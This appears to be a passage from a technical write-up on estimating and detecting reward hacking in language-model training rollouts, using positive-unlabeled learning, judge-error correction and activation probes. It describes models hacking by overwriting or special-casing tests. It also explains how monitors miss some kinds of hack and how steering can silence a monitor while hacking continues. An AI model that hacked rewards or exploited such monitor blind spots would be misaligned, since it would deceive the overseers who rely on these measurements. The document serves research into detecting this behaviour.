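**Label frequency.** Elkan and Noto's 2008 method starts with one batch in which some rollouts are flagged. The developer trains a classifier to predict the probability that a rollout is flagged, then averages its predictions over flagged rollouts held out of training. Under random flagging, the probability that a rollout is flagged is c times the probability that it is a hack. If the classes do not overlap, the probability of being a hack is 1 for every hack, so the average is c. If 6 percent of the batch is flagged and the average prediction is 0.4, then π = 0.06/0.4 = 0.15.

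*When are time-to-event models a waste of time?* (2026) notes that this average relies on random flagging. The average also depends on how much hacks and non-hacks overlap. If the average hack looks only 80 percent likely to be a hack, the average prediction falls to 0.32, and the estimate of π rises to 0.19.

Comparing densities in thousands of dimensions is impractical, so Lin and Long (2018), in *A Flexible Procedure for Mixture Proportion Estimation in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, train a classifier to tell F from U, replace each example with its predicted probability, and estimate π from these scores. They prove that the ideal classifier preserves the upper limit on π. They then use methods from multiple testing for estimating what share of many hypotheses is false. One of these methods subtracts as much of the flagged distribution from the unlabeled one as possible while leaving a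 valid distribution, as in the table of scores above.

A developer could also use the projection onto mean(F) − mean(U) as the score. With a poor score, every range of scores contains both hacks and honest rollouts, so under random flagging a poor score can only raise the limit.

**Kernels and penalized divergences.** Another approach scales the distribution of positives by a factor θ and fits it to the pool. du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama (2016), in *Class-prior Estimation for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data*, show that this usually overestimates π when the classes overlap, because the scaled copy also has to account for honest examples. Elkan and Noto's method is a special case. Their remedy is to penalize any θ for which the scaled copy exceeds the pool:

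1. Place a smooth bump, called a Gaussian kernel, at each sample point.
2. For a trial value of θ, compute β = θ × (the bump's average over F) − (its average over U) for every bump. A positive β means that θ is too large near that point.
3. Choose the θ that minimizes Σ max(0, β)²/λ − θ + 1, where λ controls the smoothing.

The −θ term raises the estimate until the penalty stops it, near 0.15 in the example. A related kernel method by Ramaswamy and colleagues represents each sample by its average kernel features, then searches for the point at which removing more of the positive sample leaves something no distribution could have produced. Neither method needs a classifier, but both depend on distances between points, which are nearly all about the same in thousands of dimensions.

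**Best-bin estimation.** Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning*, look for a set of top-scoring examples that contains almost only positives:

1. Split F and U, and train a classifier on one part to tell them apart.
2. Score the held-out part.
3. For every threshold, divide the share of U above it by the share of F above it.
4. Add a margin for sampling error, which grows as fewer flagged examples remain above the threshold.
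5. Choose the threshold with the smallest total and return its ratio, without the margin.

The margin prevents the method from choosing a tiny bin that looks pure by chance. If there are positives but no negatives above some threshold, the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the smaller sample's size. Otherwise, the method overestimates π by up to (1 − π) times the share of all negatives that fall in the bin, divided by the share of all positives that do.

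Garg and colleagues also repeat the procedure. They discard the estimated share of positives from the pool, starting with the examples that look most positive, retrain the classifier and estimate again. They compared several methods on data where π was 0.5. These are the absolute errors:

| Method | Photos, ten classes split in two | Photos, dogs and cats | Handwritten digits | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
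| Best-bin, repeated | 0.026 | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.008 |
| Best-bin, once | 0.091 | 0.176 | 0.032 | 0.011 |
| AlphaMax | 0.125 | 0.170 | 0.090 | 0.070 |
| Elkan and Noto | 0.192 | 0.226 | 0.080 | 0.120 |
| Kernel (KM2) | 0.168 | 0.331 | 0.029 | – |
| Decision tree (TIcE) | 0.251 | 0.286 | 0.056 | – |

The kernel method and TIcE, which uses a decision tree to search for a region of positives, did badly on photos even after the researchers reduced the data to 50 dimensions. On digits, the kernel method did about as well as best-bin estimation. The three other methods that ran only once had an unrealistic advantage, because the researchers used the true labels to decide when to stop training the classifier. When the classifier trained longer, it memorized the hidden positives as negatives and the estimates got much worse.

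The film reviews are the closest to rollouts, since BERT, a language model, processed them. But half of that pool was positive, so an error of 0.011 was relatively small. The same error would be more than half of a π of 0.02. The top bin is also harder to keep pure when hacks are rare. If it holds 40 percent of hacks and 0.4 percent of honest rollouts, the estimate at π = 0.02 is about 0.03, or 50 percent too high.

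### When flags favor obvious hacks

All these estimators assume that F looks like the hidden hacks. If flagging is selective, they can fail even with unlimited data and a perfectly pure bin.

In the table of scores, the high-scoring region holds 40 percent of F and 6 percent of U, which gives an estimate of π = 0.06/0.40 = 0.15. With 200 flags and a pool of 100,000, the standard error would be only about 0.013. But suppose the monitor favors obvious hacks, and only 20 percent of all hacks are in that region. If the region contains no honest rollouts, those hacks make up 6 percent of the pool, so the true π is 0.06/0.20 = 0.30, twice the estimate that was supposed to be an upper limit.

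Overlap between hacks and normal examples makes the estimate too high, and it is too low when the monitor flags mostly obvious hacks, so the estimate may look plausible only because the two errors cancel. If the monitor flags overwriting but never special-casing, and the two look different, the estimate covers only overwriting.

The table of detector performance has the same weakness, because recall on F measures recall only on the kind of hack that gets flagged. In the example, an alarm for high scores would seem to catch 40 percent of hacks but would catch only 20 percent.

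### Auditing a random sample

A developer can estimate π without assumptions about the flags by having people read a random sample of the pool. If they find 20 hacks in 1,000 rollouts, π is about 2 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 1.2 to 3.1 percent. The estimate includes only hacks that the reviewers recognize.

To use fewer human labels, the developer can have a judge model label a large random sample and correct for its errors. Let s be the judge's sensitivity, the share of hacks it flags, and t its specificity, the share of honest rollouts it passes. The judge flags a share

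p = sπ + (1 − t)(1 − π)

of the sample. Solving for π, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does, gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

π = (p + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

For example, if the judge flags 80 percent of hacks, 5 percent of honest rollouts and 14 percent of the whole sample, then π = (0.14 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05) = 0.12.

The correction becomes unreliable when hacks are rare. Suppose π is 1 percent, and the judge catches 80 percent of hacks and flags 2 percent of honest rollouts. It flags 2.78 percent of the sample, and most of those flags are wrong. If s and t are exact, the formula still returns the right value of 1 percent. But if the developer measured t on 200 honest rollouts, the standard error of π is about 1.3 percentage points, so the result is compatible with no hacks.

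Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance that shows why:

Var(π) ≈ [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − π)²·t(1 − t)/m₀ + π²·s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + t − 1)²

Here n is the number of rollouts the judge labels, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of honest rollouts and hacks used to measure its errors. At low π, the middle term dominates, so extra human labels should go mostly to honest rollouts. To reduce the example's standard error to 0.2 points, the developer would need about 7,900 honest rollouts. Reading about 2,500 random rollouts without a judge would give the same precision.

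*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at Pinterest, which measures how often users see content that breaks its rules. When the prevalence is 0.1 percent, a judge that wrongly flags 0.1 percent of acceptable content will be wrong in about half of its detections. Pinterest therefore tunes its judge mainly to avoid false alarms.

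They also sample risky content more often and weight each item by the inverse of its chance of selection. A developer could do the same using a direction's scores. Suppose 5,000 of 100,000 rollouts have high scores. Reviewers read 500 of those and find 150 hacks, then read 500 of the rest and find 2. The estimate is 0.3 × 5,000 + 0.004 × 95,000 = 1,880 hacks, or 1.9 percent. The standard error is about 0.3 points, compared with 0.4 for 1,000 rollouts chosen uniformly, and the audit finds 152 hacks instead of about 19. The two low-scoring hacks account for 380 of the estimated 1,880, so finding one more or one fewer would change the estimate by 0.19 points.

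A judge with low sensitivity makes the true rate hard to estimate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied judges of customer-facing agents that caught about a fifth of defect patterns. If such a judge flags one case in ten, the true rate could be from 29 to 56 percent, though the paper offers this range only as a rough illustration. If the judge flags nothing, no correction can recover the true rate.

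The formula gives a negative number when the judge flags fewer cases than its false alarms alone should produce. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a classifier with a specificity of 91/94, which means a false alarm rate of 3.2 percent, and set the estimate to zero whenever the classifier flagged less than that. To compute its intervals, the study resampled both whole papers and the error rates. A developer should similarly resample whole tasks, because attempts at the same task tend to resemble one another.

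### Measuring the judge's errors

The human labels used to measure s and t must come from a random sample, or one with known selection probabilities. *BAITBENCH* (2026) tests whether agents take planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Its two judge models agreed on 93.6 percent of runs, but each matched human reviewers on only 19 of 25, excluding unclear cases. The researchers chose hard cases for human review, so neither figure gives the judges' accuracy on ordinary runs.

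Accuracy also varies with the kind of task. On clear-cut contest problems in *EvilGenie* (2025), GPT-5 had one false positive and missed no known hacks. The researchers expect detection to be much harder in larger codebases, where others have reported worse results.

Even good measurements of a judge's error rates may not transfer to another model. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had judges grade two models' answers to exam questions and measured s + t − 1, the denominator of the correction. For one judge on biology questions, it was 0.18 with answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.53 with answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models led to a confident conclusion that the worse model was better.

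The checkpoints of a training run are also different models. Lee and colleagues show that error rates remain usable when only the share of hacks changes, provided that the judge's verdict depends only on whether a rollout is a hack. A change in the mix of hack types breaks this condition. Suppose a judge catches 90 percent of overwriting and 10 percent of special-casing, and falsely flags 1 percent of honest rollouts. While 90 percent of hacks are overwriting and the rest are special-casing, its sensitivity is 0.82. If training reverses the mix, its sensitivity drops to 0.18. If 30 percent of rollouts are then hacks (π = 0.30), the judge would flag 6.1 percent of rollouts, and correcting that figure with the old error rates would give an estimate of 6.3 percent.

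A fresh audit at each checkpoint avoids this. Fiedler found that the PPI++ estimator handled weak judges better than Rogan–Gladen did. PPI++ starts with the share of hacks that people find in the audit, then adds a weighted correction, which is the judge's flagging rate in the whole pool minus its rate in the audit. If people find hacks in 2 percent of the audit, and the judge flags 4 percent of the audit but 4.4 percent of the pool, a weight of 0.5 gives an estimate of 2.2 percent. A poor judge gets a weight near zero, so the estimate stays close to the share people found.

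### How π changes during training

Reinforcement learning can raise π quickly. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained models on number puzzles with a loophole and tested them on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, reward hacking on HumanEval rose from 4 percent before any of this training to 41 percent after reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-8B, it rose from 3 percent after initial fine-tuning to 17 percent after reinforcement learning.

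The hacking rate at the start of training poorly predicts how soon hacking becomes common. Deng and colleagues recorded 325 training runs, with more than 19.3 million rollouts, and looked for the first step at which at least half of the rollouts were hacks. Some models that hacked more before training took longer to reach that point. The number of attempts per problem, the order of the problems and the learning rate also affected the timing. So did chance, since repeated runs with the same settings reached that point at different times.

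An outdated estimate of π can make a working detector look broken. Suppose a detector has a recall of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 3 percent throughout training. As π rises from 2 to 50 percent, the share of rollouts it flags rises from 4.7 to 46.5 percent, and the share of those flags that are correct rises from 38 to 97 percent. A developer who still assumed that π was 2 percent would calculate a false-alarm rate of 46 percent and might discard the detector even though its flags had become more accurate.

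Developers should therefore estimate π separately for each stage of training. Deng and colleagues' simulator might help them decide when to audit. Using data from ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, it predicted the median step at which hacking took over in a 4-billion-parameter model with an average error of 11 percent. But its data include only hacks that a detector has counted, so it cannot predict types of hack that the detector misses.

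## Probes and subspaces learned from flagged and unlabeled data

A difference in means uses only the averages of F and U. A probe trained on individual rollouts can also learn a threshold, discount noisy coordinates and, if it is a neural network, learn a curved boundary around several kinds of hack. But most methods for training such a probe need an estimate of π and some protection against overfitting. Nearly all the evidence for these methods comes from image and tabular data. The results on language-model activations cover false answers and malicious commands, not reward hacking.

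### Training without honest examples

Training minimizes the average loss, called the risk. Let ℓ₊ be the loss on a rollout if it is a hack and ℓ₋ the loss if it is honest. The risk is

R = π·E₊[ℓ₊] + (1 − π)·E₋[ℓ₋]

where E₊ and E₋ are averages over hacks and honest rollouts. Without known honest rollouts, a developer cannot compute E₋[ℓ₋] directly. But the pool is a mixture, so

E_U[ℓ₋] = π·E₊[ℓ₋] + (1 − π)·E₋[ℓ₋]

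Solving for (1 − π)·E₋[ℓ₋] and substituting gives

R = π·E₊[ℓ₊] − π·E₊[ℓ₋] + E_U[ℓ₋]

If hacks are flagged at random, F can represent all hacks, so the developer can estimate every term. The formula computes the loss as if the whole pool were honest, then subtracts the hidden hacks' contribution to that loss. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* (Kiryo, Niu and colleagues, 2017) calls this estimate unbiased because it is right on average for any fixed probe.

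For a linear probe with score s(x) = w·x + a, the loss used in logistic regression simplifies this further. There, ℓ₊ − ℓ₋ = −s, so

R = E_U[ln(1 + eˢ)] − π(w·mean(F) + a)

The flagged rollouts now enter only through their average. Let q(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) be the predicted probability that x is a hack. Setting the derivatives to zero gives two conditions:

E_U[q] = π and E_U[q·x] = π·mean(F)

The pool examples that the probe predicts are hacks must make up a share π of the pool and have the same average activation as F. Any selection bias in mean(F) therefore carries over to the probe. If the developer adds a strong penalty on the length of w, then w points in the same direction as mean(F) − mean(U).

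### When the estimated risk falls below zero

The estimated risk can be negative even though the true risk cannot. A flexible network can memorize which rollouts are flagged, scoring each of them 10 and every unlabeled rollout −10, including hidden hacks. With π = 0.3, the subtracted term π·E_F[ℓ₋] is then about 3 and the other terms are nearly zero, so the estimated risk is about −3. Minimizing this estimate therefore favors memorization, although the network has learned nothing that would help it recognize new hacks.

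Kiryo and colleagues demonstrated the problem by training a network to tell even from odd handwritten digits, using 100 labeled even digits and 59,900 unlabeled digits. Its loss on new digits was at first lower than that of a network trained on labeled examples of both classes, but was higher by the end of training.

They remark that linear models usually do not overfit in this way, but a linear probe on thousands of activations can. In the earlier example with 4,096 coordinates, 200 flags, π = 0.02 and a true difference of length 5, sampling noise increases the distance between the average of F and the average honest rollout from 5 to about 6.7. New hacks score only 3.7 on average along that direction. The flagged rollouts therefore make hidden hacks seem easier to separate than they are, and the estimated risk falls without limit as the weights grow unless the weights are penalized.

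Kiryo and colleagues propose a different correction. The part of the estimate that stands for honest rollouts, r = E_U[ℓ₋] − π·E_F[ℓ₋], should never be negative, so they replace it with max(0, r). Training works as follows:

1. Shuffle F and U and divide them into small batches.
2. Compute r for a batch.
3. If r is at least −β, where β is a small tolerance, adjust the network to lower the estimated risk.
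4. If r is below −β, adjust the network to raise r instead, usually with a smaller or equal step.
5. Repeat for every batch until training ends.

The experiments tested the correction on two image datasets, one table of numerical features and one collection of newsgroup posts. They used 1,000 labeled positives and unlabeled pools in which 40 to 50 percent of examples were positive. The correction fixed the overfitting on all four datasets. On three, it also beat ordinary training that used a few hundred known negatives.

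Garg and colleagues noticed that early in training, before a network memorizes the hidden positives, it usually scores them well above the negatives. Their method, conditional value ignoring risk, uses these early scores to leave likely positives out:

1. Score every unlabeled rollout with the current classifier.
2. Set aside the share π that looks most like hacks.
3. Train for one pass through the data, with F as hacks and the remaining unlabeled rollouts as honest.
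4. Return the set-aside rollouts to the pool, score everything again and repeat until the training error stops improving.

The table compares accuracy when the methods know π, which is 0.5 in every case.

| Method | Photos, ten classes split in two | Photos, dogs and cats | Handwritten digits | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional value ignoring risk | 82.3% | 73.3% | 96.3% | 87.4% |
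| Non-negative risk | 77.2% | 71.8% | 96.1% | 86.2% |
| Unbiased risk | 76.7% | 68.8% | 95.2% | 85.9% |
| Whole pool treated as negative | 76.9% | 67.3% | 94.2% | 86.1% |

The researchers used true labels to decide when to stop training the last two methods, as they did when comparing estimators. The gains on film reviews are small, and in that experiment they fine-tuned the whole language model instead of training a probe on fixed activations.

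### What a wrong class prior changes

Suppose the developer uses π′ where the true share is π. A flexible classifier that minimizes the unbiased risk with the logistic loss then predicts

q(x) = (π′/π)·η(x)

where η(x) is the true probability that x is a hack. (Where this would exceed 1, the score grows without limit.) The ranking of rollouts stays the same, apart from ties at the top, but the boundary moves. The classifier raises an alarm when q exceeds 0.5, which now means when η exceeds π/(2π′). If π is 0.10 and the developer uses 0.15, the classifier flags anything with at least a one-in-three chance of being a hack. If they use 0.05, it never raises an alarm.

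For a linear probe, the two conditions above imply that E_U[q·(x − mean(F))] = 0. If hacks and honest rollouts are normally distributed with the same covariance Σ, this reduces to

kΣw = mδ

where k and m are positive numbers that depend on π′. So w points along Σ⁻¹δ for any π′ that gives a finite solution, and a wrong value changes only the length of w and the threshold. When the two classes have different covariances, the left side becomes (k₊Σ₊ + k₋Σ₋)w, and a wrong π′ also turns the vector.

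Kiryo and colleagues tested their corrected method with values of π from 20 percent too low to 20 percent too high. On handwritten digits, larger errors hurt performance more, and underestimates were worse than overestimates. On the other datasets, a slightly high value worked as well as the true one or better. They suggest that a higher value triggers the correction more often and so reduces overfitting.

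Methods that optimize the ranking depend less on π. *Partial AUC Maximization from Positive-unlabeled Data* trains classifiers to maximize the partial AUC, which measures recall only at false-alarm rates up to a low limit, here 20 percent. On one image dataset, a standard method estimated π as 0.38 when the true value was 0.20. Using this estimate instead of the true value lowered the partial AUC only from 0.578 to 0.571.

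### The risk in picking reliable negatives

An older approach picks out "reliable negatives", the unlabeled examples least like F, and trains an ordinary classifier to separate them from F. Bekker and Davis justify this with the probabilistic gap assumption, under which clearer hacks are flagged more often. An unlabeled rollout that scores below every flagged one is then probably honest.

This can fail badly when flags depend on the type of hack. If a monitor catches only hacks that overwrite the tests, examples of special-casing may look nothing like those in F. The "reliable negatives" would then include these examples, and the new classifier would learn to classify special-casing as honest.

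The selection also reinforces errors in the direction used for scoring, v. If honest rollouts are normally distributed, those with low scores have mean μ₋ − cΣv for some positive c. Subtracting this from the mean of a fair sample of hacks gives δ + cΣv. The new direction therefore carries over any noise in v, and the close agreement between the two vectors would look like evidence that v is correct.

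*Partial AUC Maximization from Positive-unlabeled Data* measured how many positives end up among such negatives in an earlier method, which ranks unlabeled examples by score and treats those in a chosen range as negative. On seven of eight image and tabular datasets, the chosen negatives contained more positives than a random choice would have. When 10 percent of the pool was positive, 12 to 22 percent of the chosen negatives were positive on those seven datasets. The method tended to fall further short of one given the true negatives when its chosen negatives contained more positives.

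That method picks negatives from near the top of the ranking, since those are the ones that matter for partial AUC, but examples there are especially likely to be positives. Picking from the bottom should include fewer positives by mistake if the flags are fair, but it would leave out the honest rollouts that most resemble hacks, which are the most important ones for training a classifier.

When hacks are rare, treating the whole pool as honest may be enough. In the same paper's mammography dataset, 2.3 percent of cases are positive. With 30 labeled positives, treating every unlabeled case as negative gave a partial AUC of 0.780 at false-alarm rates up to 10 percent, compared with 0.784 for the paper's new method and 0.001 for the non-negative risk. The non-negative risk was designed for accuracy on balanced classes, and results from pools that are half positive are weak evidence of how it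 performs at π = 0.02.

### HaloScope: a subspace from unlabeled answers

Du, Xiao and Li (2024), in *HaloScope*, dispensed with flags altogether. They wanted to detect hallucinations, meaning false statements that a language model presents as fact, using only a pool of the model's answers. They describe the pool as the same kind of mixture as U, with an unknown share π of hallucinations. The method has five steps:

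1. Give the model each question with its answer, record the activation at the last token in one layer, and subtract the pool's average.
2. Apply singular value decomposition, which finds perpendicular directions v₁, v₂ and so on, in order of how much the pool varies along them.
3. Score each centered activation f by ζ = (1/k) Σⱼ σⱼ(f·vⱼ)², where σⱼ measures the variation along vⱼ and the sum covers the top k directions.
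4. Label answers with scores above a threshold T as hallucinated and the rest as truthful.
5. Train a small neural network on these estimated labels and use it to judge new answers.

The score is high for answers far from the pool's center along its main directions. Du and colleagues assume that most answers are truthful and that hallucinations lie farther out.

HaloScope was tested on four question-answering datasets. The table gives the AUC for a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 chat model and for OPT, an older 6.7-billion-parameter model. The competing methods include measures of the model's uncertainty, checks of whether repeated answers agree, and contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe to assign opposite truth values to a statement and its negation.

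| Dataset | HaloScope, LLaMA-2 | Best competitor, LLaMA-2 | HaloScope, OPT | Best competitor, OPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.786 | 0.680 | 0.732 | 0.639 |
| TriviaQA | 0.774 | 0.760 | 0.724 | 0.715 |
| CoQA | 0.764 | 0.747 | 0.776 | 0.712 |
| TyDiQA-GP | 0.940 | 0.804 | 0.810 | 0.753 |

On TruthfulQA, a classifier trained on true labels for the same LLaMA-2 answers reached an AUC of 0.810, only slightly above HaloScope. A subspace computed from TriviaQA answers worked almost as well on TruthfulQA, with an AUC of 0.763. Middle layers gave the best results, and the trained network did better than ζ alone on all four datasets.

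These are strong results for a method without training labels, but Du and colleagues did use 100 labeled validation questions to choose the layer, k and T. They counted an answer as truthful if its similarity to a reference answer, as measured automatically, was high enough, so the AUCs partly reflect errors in that measure.

Later work applies related ideas to other problems. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (Du, 2025) presents HaloScope alongside a method for detecting malicious prompts to models that read both text and images. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) uses linear probes to extend preference labels to unlabeled data, then fine-tunes a model on the result.

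It is less clear whether detection without labels works on long outputs. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) tested a range of unsupervised hallucination detectors on Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, and all performed close to chance on long answers. Most of these detectors measure uncertainty or agreement between answers, so the result does not directly apply to HaloScope. But HaloScope succeeded on answers that were much shorter than rollouts.

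### Why the largest variation may be something else

The covariance of the pool is Σ + π(1 − π)δδᵀ, so hacking adds π(1 − π)‖δ‖² to the variance along δ. With π = 0.02 and ‖δ‖ = 5, that is only 0.49. Differences in task, programming language or length could easily add more variance.

In the toy model, honest attempts are at (6, 0) on task A and (0, 0) on task B, and hacks are at (9, 4) and (3, 4). If 2 percent of the pool are hacks, split evenly between the tasks, the direction of largest variation is (1.00, 0.03), which separates the tasks. Squared distances from the center along it, which are HaloScope's score with k = 1 apart from a constant factor, are as follows:

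| Attempt | Score |
|---|---|
| Honest, task A | 8.6 |
| Honest, task B | 9.4 |
| Hack, task A | 36.5 |
| Hack, task B | 0.002 |

The method would catch the hacks on task A but rate those on task B as the most typical rollouts in the pool. Hacks on task B would still rank below honest work if the method included the second direction, because the score gives more weight to directions with more variation.

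In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in language-model activations. They tested several unsupervised methods, including CCS and a probe along the direction of largest variation between "yes" and "no" versions of each statement. On math problems, adding a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. On statements from a fact-checking website, nearly all methods tracked political leaning better than factual accuracy, even when prompted about accuracy.

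They also trained probes to separate safe from malicious sequences of computer commands. When 99 percent of the training examples were safe, no unsupervised method had an AUC above 0.75. A probe trained only on labeled statements about which of two numbers is larger reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, but 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter version. Labels from an unrelated task can therefore help, though not reliably.

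Flags from the pool itself can show which variation matters and which end of a direction is the bad one, which unsupervised methods cannot determine. In the example with 4,096 coordinates, 10 flags gave a direction with a cosine of only 0.24 with δ. If the developer first used the pool to find 50 directions that together contain δ, and then computed mean(F) − mean(U) within them, the noise would shrink and the cosine would rise to 0.91. If those 50 directions contained only half of δ's squared length, the cosine would be 0.59. The developer should therefore err toward keeping more directions, and may not need the subspace if there are many flags.

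### Weights are not patterns

A probe's weight vector specifies how to combine activations to detect a behavior, but not how the behavior changes those activations. Haufe and colleagues explained this distinction in 2014 for brain imaging, where researchers had been reading classifier weights as maps of brain activity.

Suppose hacking raises the first of two activations by 2 and leaves the second alone, so the pattern is δ = (2, 0). Task difficulty moves both activations up and down together, so within each class both have a variance of 10 and their covariance is 9. The best linear detector has weights

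w = Σ⁻¹δ = (1.05, −0.95)

The second activation contains no information about hacking by itself, but it varies with task difficulty, so subtracting it from the first removes most of the noise that difficulty adds. Assuming normal distributions, the AUC is 0.85 along w and 0.67 along δ. But anyone who interpreted w as the effect of hacking would wrongly conclude that hacking lowers the second activation, and steering along w would change that activation even though hacking never affects it.

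Multiplying the weights by the covariance recovers the pattern, which here is Σw = (2, 0). A developer can do this without labels by using the pool's covariance, which gives the same direction because hidden hacks add variance to the pool only along δ. Equivalently, they can measure how each activation covaries with the probe's score across the pool. For this ideal probe, the result has the same direction as mean(F) − mean(U). This doesn't establish whether the pattern works for steering.

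### Choosing a probe without known negatives

A developer has to choose a layer, a training method and the strength of any penalty. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* that many papers on positive-unlabeled learning make such choices with a validation set that contains known negatives. They recommend two measures that need only held-out parts of F and U.

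One is a substitute for accuracy:

2π × (share of F called hacks) + (share of U called honest)

With fair flags and a random pool, this equals the true accuracy plus π on average, so it ranks probes in the same order as true accuracy does. But accuracy is a poor way to compare probes when hacks are rare. At π = 0.02, a probe that catches 90 percent of hacks with a false-alarm rate of 3 percent is 96.9 percent accurate, while a probe that never predicts a hack is 98 percent accurate.

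The other measure is the AUC between F and U, which ranks directions in the same order as their true AUCs and does not require π. It is the better choice for comparing directions, but it does not help set the threshold.

Wang, Wu and colleagues also confirmed that methods designed for a random pool, such as the unbiased risk, do much worse when the pool contains only what is left after flagging. The simplest remedy is to put the flagged rollouts back into U when averaging over the pool. No algorithm was best on every dataset and measure, and some early, simple methods did well.

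A pretrained model could reduce the number of choices. In *In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on synthetic datasets to take labeled positives and an unlabeled pool as input and classify the pool in a single pass. It beat four standard methods in average AUC and accuracy on 20 tabular benchmarks. They did not test it on language-model activations, which have far more features than a typical table.

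With few flags, any of these comparisons is noisy. If a probe catches 90 percent of 40 held-out flagged rollouts, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so the best of 30 layers may have scored highest by chance. The held-out rollouts should come from different tasks than the training set, or a probe that has memorized tasks will score well. If the monitor mostly catches overwriting, held-out flags will favor a probe that detects overwriting. Twenty hacks from a random audit are too few to train a good probe, but they could show that the chosen probe misses special-casing.

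## When a direction that detects a behavior also controls it

A direction detects hacking if projections onto it separate hacks from honest rollouts. It controls hacking if shifting activations along it changes how often the model hacks and little else. Several studies from 2026 found directions that do one but not the other, though developers often measure whether a direction detects hacking and assume that it also controls it.

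### How detection can succeed while control fails

Suppose two activations in a layer are related to hacking. The first represents whether the tests contradict each other, and the second represents the decision to cheat. Only the second affects what the model does next. Honest rollouts average (0, 0) and hacks average (4, 1), because the model hacks mostly when the tests contradict each other. Each activation has a standard deviation of 1 within each class.

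| Direction | AUC | Change in the decision per unit of steering |
|---|---|---|
| First activation, (1, 0) | 0.998 | 0 |
| Second activation, (0, 1) | 0.76 | 1 |
| Difference in means, (0.97, 0.24) | 0.998 | 0.24 |

Steering by −4 along the first activation moves the average hack from (4, 1) to (0, 1). A monitor that reads this direction would stop flagging hacks, but the model would hack as often as before. A developer who judged the steering by the monitor's score would wrongly conclude that it had worked.

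The difference in means does control hacking here, but inefficiently. Subtracting all of (4, 1) resets the decision, but 94 percent of the squared length of that change is in the activation that registers contradictory tests. The model might hack less but also lose information about what is wrong with the tests.

### Detecting the situation instead of the behavior

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) found a real case of this kind in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*. They asked Gemma 2-2B-it, a small Google model, 50 questions about things that do not exist, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 matched questions about real things. From layer 5 onward, a linear probe separated the two sets perfectly. The difference in means also separated them perfectly, but steering along it made the model refuse less often and invent more answers.

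To find a direction that does control refusal, they used the model's output weights, which hold one vector for each token the model can produce. They averaged the vectors for words that tend to open a refusal, such as "cannot", and subtracted the average for words that tend to open an answer, such as "Yes". This refusal direction had a cosine of −0.06 with the difference in means and 0.12 with a detection direction that they also built from output weights. Unrelated vectors with that many dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

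For a different behavior, wrapping JSON output in code fences, one direction detected the fences, and adding it removed them from every answer. None of 100 random directions or 10 directions built from irrelevant word pairs had any effect. However, the difference in average activations between fenced and unfenced answers was nearly perpendicular to the direction that worked. The cosine between a detector and a steering vector therefore does not tell a developer whether a behavior can be steered. Galeone and colleagues suggest checking instead whether the steering direction also detects the behavior. The code-fence direction had an AUC near 1, compared with about 0.7 for the refusal direction.

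The choice of labels probably explains much of the gap for invented answers. The labels recorded whether the question was about something real, not whether the model made something up, so the probe detected a property of the question. The equivalent for reward hacking would be a direction that detects impossible tests, which a flagged set could easily produce if most flags came from impossible tasks.

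Galeone and colleagues partly closed the gap by rotating their detection direction 15 degrees toward the refusal direction. On harder questions, refusals rose from 40 to 73 percent for obviously invented things and from 13 to 60 percent for subtler ones, with one new error on 55 real questions. It is unclear how much the rotation contributed, because the unrotated direction did about as well in a preliminary test on 20 invented things.

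*Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters on 500 trivia questions. Roy and colleagues computed a direction from the activations behind right and wrong answers and steered along it at six strengths. Steering did not correct a single wrong answer in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength.

This result is weaker evidence against steering than it seems. Steering cannot supply a fact the model never learned, and Roy and colleagues did not count "I don't know" as a success. They also steered at only one token position, and their probes were weak, with AUCs from 0.58 to 0.73.

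Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, steered three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters toward "unknown" on questions the models had answered wrongly. Abstentions rose by 18 to 44 percentage points when a model's repeated answers had been inconsistent, but by only 2 to 5 points when it had kept giving the same wrong answer. Steering produced correct answers about as often as a random vector did, so the direction controlled whether a model answered but not its accuracy.

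### Why the best detector is rarely the best steering direction

Sadeghi and Becker's main experiments compare a whole family of directions for the same concept. With Σ the covariance within classes and I the identity matrix, they compute

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ

and scale it to length one. A small λ gives a direction close to the whitened difference in means. A large λ gives the plain difference. They measure λ in multiples of the average variance per activation.

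Stronger steering can make any direction look more effective, so they compare directions at strengths that produce equally large side effects. They measure the side effect as the KL divergence between the model's next-token predictions with and without steering, averaged over neutral sentences. It is zero if steering leaves those predictions unchanged.

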